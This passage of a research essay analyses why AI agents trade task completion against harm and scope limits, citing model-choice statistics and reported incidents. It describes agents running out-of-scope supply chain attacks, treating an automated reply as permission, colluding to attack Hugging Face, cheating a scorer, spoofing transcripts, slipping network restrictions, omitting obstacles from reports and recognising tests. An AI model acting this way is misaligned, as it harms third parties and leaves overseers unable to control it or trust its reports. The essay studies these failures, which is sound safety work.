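On conflicts left out of the fitting, this formula explained 55.8% of the variation in $d$. Importance alone explained 23.4% and severity alone 30.2%. Letting the effect of a goal depend on the harm it was paired with raised the figure only to 59.2%. So the model's choices look roughly like a weighted sum, in which a more important goal makes every harm more acceptable. Much of the remaining variation depends on the particular goal or harm, since giving each its own fitted effect raised the figure to 81.0%.

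We would expect this from a model trained on a summed reward, but the study doesn't show that training rewards caused it. The model could also have learned it from text in which people weigh goals against harms.

The setting greatly changed the model's choices. Jaipersaud and Creager placed 94 of the conflicts in fictional workplaces and varied how the model had to respond.

| Setting | Harmful outcome |
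|---|---|
| Short story, one-letter answer | 37.5% |
| Short story, answer in free text | 47.8% |
| Short story, answer by calling a tool | 73.8% |
| Mailbox, harmful action spelled out | 45.3% |
| Mailbox, agent must work out the action | 25.4% |
| Mailbox, agent must also find the facts | 2.8% |

Adding a story shifted $d$ by about 7.5 towards refusal but largely preserved the order of the conflicts, so the short prompts still roughly showed which conflicts were riskiest. Asking for a tool call instead of free text shifted $d$ away from refusal. A test that only asks a model what it would do may therefore underestimate how often the model does harm when it has tools.

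The 2.8% in the last row is a share of all runs, including the 84% that ended without the agent either doing the harm or refusing. About 17% of the remaining runs were harmful, and a more capable agent would do harm at that rate if it reached a decision every time and chose in the same proportions. These figures are rough, because an author who checked 30 of the runs agreed with the judging model on only 25.

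### GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers report a similar tension in their newest agents. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which draws on a *Wall Street Journal* report, the model had improved on "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete, but was worse at staying within the limits users set. It sometimes carried on without asking permission, or used outside tools when this could be unsafe. It was also less reliable when explaining what it had done.

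Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment, and that it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The two goals conflict in some cases, since an agent that asks before every doubtful step will finish less work unattended. But, as with refusals, a model could improve at both by learning to tell an obstacle it may work around, such as a failing test, from one it must respect, such as a missing permission.

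GPT-6.1 Astra behaved as we would expect if training had rewarded completing tasks more strongly than staying within limits. OpenAI hadn't established the cause when it shelved the model, and said it would investigate.

### Simulated tests that disagree

OpenAI had reported progress on the same problem with the previous model. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* states that GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that monitoring flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, or about once every 1,600 tasks and once every 740.

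The UK AI Security Institute, or AISI, found the opposite order in its own simulations. It tested the models on security tasks and recorded how often they attacked simulated software outside the scope of the test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the rates of completed attacks:

| Model | Runs with a completed out-of-scope attack |
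|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Both results may be right. Most coding tasks give an agent little reason to go out of scope, but a hard security task may give it a strong one. A model can therefore breach limits less often in ordinary work and more often when staying within them would keep it from completing the task.

The rate of completed attacks also depends on skill, since a weaker model might attempt the same attack and fail. Skill is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because AISI also found that Astra engaged in a range of unsanctioned activity more often than the other two models.

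AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on other systems, so unclear instructions can't fully explain the attacks. Astra often asked for permission first, which the other two models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor who said no might have prevented some of these attacks.

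### Incidents on the live internet

Some agents have also breached limits outside simulations. AISI ran one security challenge 122 times with several models and found that agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in ten runs. It counted 19 actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The task prompt named the networks in scope, but AISI had given the agents internet access for downloading tools. OpenAI reports that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and couldn't use this access, which AISI considers a possible contributing cause.

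The largest known incident began in July 2026 in one of OpenAI's security evaluations. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

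In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept cheated results. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that, in METR's reconstruction, the motive for the attack was to understand how the scorer worked. The agents were therefore pursuing a high score more than the task it was meant to measure. This could happen even if no safety reward was underweighted, since a model trained on many automatic tests could learn to look for whatever satisfies the test.

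The incident also shows why detection rates may be low. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. A judge that reads only the transcript would miss some breaches in such runs, and training would then reward the missed breaches.

Detecting a violation quickly doesn't change what an agent learns unless the detection affects the reward. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got around network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring flagged this after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models and later resumed it with the models' internet access cut off. Cutting off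 access enforces the limit without relying on the agent to follow it, but it can't teach the agent how to behave when it has access.

### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multi-step professional work. Zvi's commentary on the system card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, particularly those of agents' work. If so, better task performance didn't require more breaches of limits.

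Two other findings from the card make this less certain. GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, and it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer in tests than it is in use. AISI names the same problem as the main limitation of its simulations.

### What a controlled comparison would need

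We can't tell from these incidents whether the task reward dominated in training, because developers publish little about the rewards they combine. OpenAI says that its alignment improvements for GPT-6 Astra ranged from the pre-training data to grading during RL, but this leaves unclear how large the penalty for a breach was relative to the reward for completing a task. METR has called for investigations into whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular RL runs, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

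Several other explanations fit the same behaviour. An agent may have learned to respect limits in its training tasks but fail to apply them in an unfamiliar setting. It may have misread what its instructions allowed. The test may also have contributed, since AISI switched off classifiers that would normally block such attacks, and a model that recognises a simulation may act as if its actions have no real consequences. These causes can also combine. For example, a weak penalty may do little harm until the instructions are unclear.

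To isolate the effect of the rewards, a developer would train several copies of one model on the same tasks with the same computing budget, changing only the penalty for a breach. A second set of runs would keep the penalty fixed and vary the share of breaches that the detector catches. Each setting would need several random seeds. The tasks should include some that the agent can finish within its limits and some that it can't, because only in the second kind must the agent choose between breaking a limit and leaving the task unfinished.

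The developer would also need a record of every breach, made independently of the detector used in training and stored where the agent can't alter it. Otherwise an agent that had learned to evade the detector would look like one that had learned to respect the limits. Testing the finished models in new environments, with both clear and vague instructions, would help separate the effect of the rewards from poor generalisation and misunderstanding. The developer should count attempted breaches as well as completed ones, so that a less skilled agent doesn't appear more careful.

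Such a study would have to be large. At the rates in OpenAI's coding simulation, 1,000 tasks would produce on average 0.6 serious flags for Astra and 1.3 for Sol, far too few to tell the two models apart.
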